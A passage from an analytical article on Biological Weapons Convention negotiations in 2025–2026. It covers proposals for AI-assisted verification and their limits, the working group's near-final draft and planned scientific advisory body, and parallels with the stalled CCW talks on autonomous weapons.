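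The proposal's main difficulty is a lack of data for AI to analyse. The IAEA can use AI on camera footage because states have allowed it to install cameras, but the BWC has no inspectors to collect data, and many parties do not take part in its yearly exchange of information. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification regime to which the parties have not agreed, though it could help them collect, compare and interpret information. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) likewise treats AI as an aid to analysts and argues that people should decide whether a state has broken the treaty.

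False accusations would be a serious problem. If one laboratory in 10,000 were working on a weapon, a program that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the innocent ones would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. Vaccine plants and weapon plants use much of the same equipment, so inspectors would have to visit to tell them apart, and the parties have not agreed to such visits.

The United States held a side event on the idea at the BWC parties' annual meeting in December 2025. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* gives a sceptical account of what had come of the speech by then. By August 2026 the American delegation was raising questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft text on verification. Diplomats in Geneva were discussing which verification topics to hand to a further working group, and whether any resulting arrangements could bind states.

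### Another forum that needs everyone's consent

That draft belongs to the BWC working group, which must report to a review conference in 2027. Richard Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text by the end of August, either in formal session or informally. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, followed by the parties' annual meeting from 14 to 16 December.

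The part of the draft most useful for AI would set up a standing body to advise the parties on science, which the BWC has never had. Experts would serve in a personal capacity and report every year, and they could form temporary groups on particular subjects, much as the OPCW did on AI. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, opened the August session by citing reports that AI had designed viruses unknown in nature. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures should also cover threats to agriculture and materiel, which would give the advisers much to work on besides AI.

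The talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) give reason for caution about the 93.5 per cent. Delegates there had also agreed on most of a text before American and Russian diplomats reportedly reopened it on the last night. Green passages in the BWC draft are just as provisional, because a state can abandon them if the whole report fails. On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted informally. Meyer told them that diplomats "are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody".

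Russia has also used the same procedural tactic in both forums. Since 2022 its objections over observers have reduced the BWC's annual meetings to the bare decisions needed to schedule the next ones, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). Other states have also been obstacles. Guthrie names Iran as the delegation that repeatedly reopened settled points in December 2025. In August the United States was the only state that declined to join a compromise on how to choose the scientific advisers, and it also resisted letting non-party donors, such as the European Union, pay for cooperation projects.

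If the BWC follows the CCW's pattern, the most likely results in December are an extension or a thinner text. The working group has already been extended once, adding a February session after it failed to finish in December 2025. Delay would do more harm to the BWC because its review conferences meet only every five years or so. Meyer wants the 2027 conference to be able to put decisions into effect at once, rather than leave them until the next one in 2032. At the CCW conference in November, he complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

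States that lose patience with the BWC could not simply write their own treaty, as the landmine campaigners did, because the BWC already contains the ban they would want. It lacks a means of verification, but if the states that others suspect stayed out of a separate verification treaty, its inspectors would mostly visit the wrong laboratories. The parties could still do some of the work outside the BWC. Guthrie reports that individual delegates have begun to mention the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. The UN Secretary-General can already investigate alleged use under a procedure that the General Assembly endorsed in the 1980s, and no state can veto such an investigation. Willing governments could also agree on common rules for checking DNA orders and the customers of cloud laboratories without waiting for consensus in Geneva. Those rules would bind companies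 in the participating countries, whoever their customers were.
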